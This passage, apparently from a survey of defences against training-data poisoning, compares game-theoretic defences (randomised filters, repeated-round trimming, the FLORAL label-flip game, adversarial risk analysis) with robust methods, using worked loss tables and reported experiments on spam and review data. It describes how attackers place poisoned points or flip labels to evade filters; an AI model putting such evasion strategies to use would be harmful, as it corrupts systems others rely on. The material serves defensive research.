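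If both players make fixed choices, each will usually want to change in response to the other. The attacker puts the poison just inside the cut-off, so the designer tightens the filter slightly and catches it. The attacker then moves the poison further in. Eventually, tightening the filter does more harm by removing genuine data than the poison does. The designer relaxes the filter, and the attacker moves the poison back out. Ou and Samavi conclude that an equilibrium in fixed choices is very unlikely, but they prove that one exists if the players may choose at random.

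The designer's losses in the earlier table lead to the same cycle if the attacker cares only about doing harm. The subtle attack is best against the strict filter, the light filter is best against the subtle attack, the crude attack is best against the light filter, and the strict filter is best against the crude attack. A designer who uses the strict filter 90% of the time, chosen at random, loses an average of

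0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.7

to the crude attack and

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7

to the subtle one. Both are below the 6 that the strict filter can lose when used every time.

Ou and Samavi set the probabilities so that the attacker expects the same gain at every cut-off in use. Suppose a poisoned example does twice as much damage at a wide cut-off as at a narrow one, and the designer uses the wide cut-off half the time. Poison placed at the narrow cut-off always survives, while poison placed at the wide one survives half the time, so the expected damage is the same.

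They tested this on 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. One version of the defence chose randomly between two filter strengths, removing 5.8% of the data with a probability of 51.2%, and 15.7% otherwise. The resulting classifier was 85.6% accurate. A version with three strengths reached 86.1%, and adding more made little difference. Both versions did better than any fixed filter they tried when the attacker knew the fixed filter's strength. They based the calculation on the damage they had measured when testing fixed filters on the same dataset, and a designer facing an unknown attack would not have those figures.

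The game is zero-sum, so the improvement comes from randomness rather than from knowing what the attacker wants. The improvement also depends on the attacker being unable to discover the chosen strength before placing the poison. The model assumes that the poison barely moves the centre of the data. Centroid filters collapsed in Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, which shows that this assumption is unsafe unless the designer estimates the centre robustly.

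### Repeated rounds of poisoning

Many organisations collect data continually, so the collector and the attacker can each react to what the other has just done. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* compares a single round to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players act aggressively although both would be better off with restraint. Over many rounds, the collector can reward restraint. Under a strategy called tit-for-tat, the collector trims lightly as long as data quality is acceptable. If quality falls too far, the collector trims strictly from then on.

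Whether an attacker cooperates depends on the value of future rounds. Suppose an aggressive attacker gains g in a round and escapes notice with probability p, while a cooperative one gives up s of that gain. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, cooperation is worth (g − s)/(1 − d) in total and aggression g/(1 − dp). The attacker should cooperate if

s < g(d − dp)/(1 − dp).

With d at 0.9 and p at 0.5, the attacker is better off cooperating as long as it gives up less than about 82% of the gain by doing so. If the collector never notices aggression, p is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so the attacker is never better off cooperating.

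Chance variation in data quality can end the cooperation by mistake. An alternative, the elastic strategy, adjusts the next cut-off in proportion to the attacker's last move, so one bad round doesn't end it.

The benefits in the experiments were small. On a dataset of 600 examples, a support vector machine was 96.8% accurate without poison and 95.5% accurate under a heavy attack with no defence. Under the same attack, it was 96.1% accurate with tit-for-tat, up to 95.7% with the elastic strategy and 94.9% with a fixed cut-off. In separate clustering tests, doing nothing worked best when poison made up at most 1% of the data, because trimming removed too many genuine values.

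The attacker in these tests was also programmed to follow the strategies in the theory. The results show what happens if an attacker responds to incentives as expected, but not whether a real one would. The attacker must also be able to see how the collector trimmed the previous round's data, which many collectors would prefer to keep secret.

### A game over labels

Bal and colleagues built FLORAL, a defence against attackers who flip training labels. They make three objections to minimax training. First, the attacker wants errors on new data, and training loss is only a proxy for those errors, so maximising it may not match what the attacker would do. Second, with the hinge loss, minimax training protects mainly against flipped labels far from the boundary. These are comparatively easy to spot, and they do less harm than flips among the examples that determine the boundary. Third, there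 are so many combinations of labels that searching for the worst one takes too long.

FLORAL instead trains a support vector machine through repeated rounds of a Stackelberg game. The machine gives each training example a number for how strongly that example influences the boundary. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the most influential examples and flips the labels of a random half. The machine then adjusts its boundary slightly to fit the altered labels. Because the flips differ each time, the machine learns not to depend too heavily on any one label. Bal and colleagues proved that if training starts close enough to an equilibrium, it stays close and converges to it.

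The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, at the highest poisoning levels the researchers tested. The artificial dataset has 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, and the other has 50,000 film reviews. Curie removes suspicious examples by clustering, K-LID gives them less weight, and RoBERTa is a language model they fine-tuned on the reviews.

| Method | Artificial data, 25% of labels flipped | Film reviews, 40% of labels flipped |
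|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 76.8 | 86.4 |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| Biggio and colleagues' kernel correction | 69.3 | 85.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Curie | 69.7 | 85.9 |
| K-LID | 69.0 | 85.9 |
| RoBERTa | – | 77.2 |

FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9 percentage points on the film reviews, but little of that gain can come from the game. FLORAL trains a support vector machine on features taken from RoBERTa, and an ordinary support vector machine trained on such features already reaches 85.8%. FLORAL reaches 86.4%, compared with 85.9% for the best robust baseline.

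The lead on the artificial data is larger, at 4.7 points, but at 10% poisoning FLORAL only matched Curie and K-LID, at 90.7%. The test attack there flipped labels far from a linear classifier's boundary, which is close to the attacks that Bal and colleagues consider easy to spot. The result suggests the training makes the boundary less sensitive to wrong labels in general, but it does not confirm the game's prediction about which labels an attacker would choose. On clean data, FLORAL lost almost no accuracy.

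FLORAL's attacker has a different objective from the model, so the game is not zero-sum. But the attacker still wants only to do damage, and its only constraint is a limit on the number of label flips. The game describes damage better, whereas the spam games describe a sender who runs a business.

### How much a designer can know about an attacker

Farokhi argues for robust methods because they need no model of the attacker's motives, which a designer rarely has good evidence about. A designer can use account records to bound how many emails an outsider can submit, but has no comparable evidence of what that person hopes to gain. A robust guarantee also holds against several attackers with conflicting aims. The spam games combine all senders into one player, although Brückner and colleagues allow each email to have its own weight.

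The main complaint about worst-case methods is that they are too pessimistic. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster who wants to make money from stolen account details is not trying to minimise the email provider's accuracy. A defence against the most damaging attack may sacrifice accuracy to prevent an attack that no one has a reason to make. The 48 to 9 result supports this complaint for spam.

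Robust methods also rely on a guess, the corruption budget, but the designer can raise it to be cautious. In the spam game, the designer can similarly assume that rewriting takes little effort, but no value of β accounts for a sender who wants something other than delivery.

Another objection to game-theoretic defences, from Rios Insua and colleagues, is that standard games assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's costs and options, and knows that the other has the same knowledge. This is hard to justify in security, where both sides hide information. An attacker almost never knows everything about a system, unless perhaps they are an insider, and the designer knows even less about the attacker's finances. In 2020, Rios Insua and colleagues knew of no extension of Dalvi and colleagues' work that had dropped the assumption.

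Their alternative is adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method. The designer describes the attacker's aims and costs with probabilities, uses these to forecast how likely each attack is, and chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss. In the earlier table, let q be the probability of the crude attack. The expected losses are

strict filter: 5q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − q

light filter: 12q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 9q.

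The light filter loses less on average if q is below 30%. At 10%, it loses 3.9 and the strict filter loses 5.9, while at 50% it loses 7.5 and the strict filter loses 5.5. The designer no longer has to be certain about the attacker's motives to choose the light filter, as long as they are confident enough that a crude attack is unlikely.

The designer still has to estimate the probabilities, and a designer who cannot estimate β may find it just as hard to say how likely its different values are. A forecast can also become circular, because the attacker's choice depends on the attacker's beliefs about the designer, which depend on the designer's beliefs about the attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues note that modelling such beliefs explicitly can lead to an endless series of decision problems, so the designer has to stop at some level. An average also gives no protection when an unlikely attack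 happens.

### Choosing between the two approaches

A robust method is better when the designer can limit access to the data but knows little about who might corrupt it or why. It also suits cases where errors may be accidental, or where a single failure would do serious and lasting harm. Most poisoning of large web datasets meets these conditions. The attacker may act only once, months before training, so the designer has no earlier attempts to learn from.

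A game is more useful against a persistent opponent with a stable commercial motive, such as a spammer or a card fraudster. The designer sees many attacks, can tell which alterations are expensive for the attacker, and can retrain after a mistake. Games also appear more useful when training data are scarce and inputs change quickly, since their gains over ordinary spam filters were greatest with small training sets and almost vanished on three months of mail.

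The type of game should match what the attacker can observe. Brückner and Scheffer advise against the Nash model if outsiders can test the filter by sending messages to their own accounts. A Stackelberg game fits better in that case. The Nash model is suitable only if the filter is secret, the opponent is rational and the game has a single equilibrium. Randomising the filter is worth considering even if the designer knows nothing about the attacker's motives, provided the random choice stays secret.

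A designer can also use a prediction about the attacker while limiting the damage if it is wrong. In the earlier table, choosing at random between the strict filter (60% of the time) and the light one (40%) gives an average loss of 4.8 if the attack is subtle, as predicted, and 7.8 if it is crude. The strict filter alone gives losses of 6 for a subtle attack and 5 for a crude one, and the light filter alone gives 3 and 12. A designer who could not accept an average loss above 8 could use this mixture but would have to reject the light filter alone, however confident they were in the prediction.
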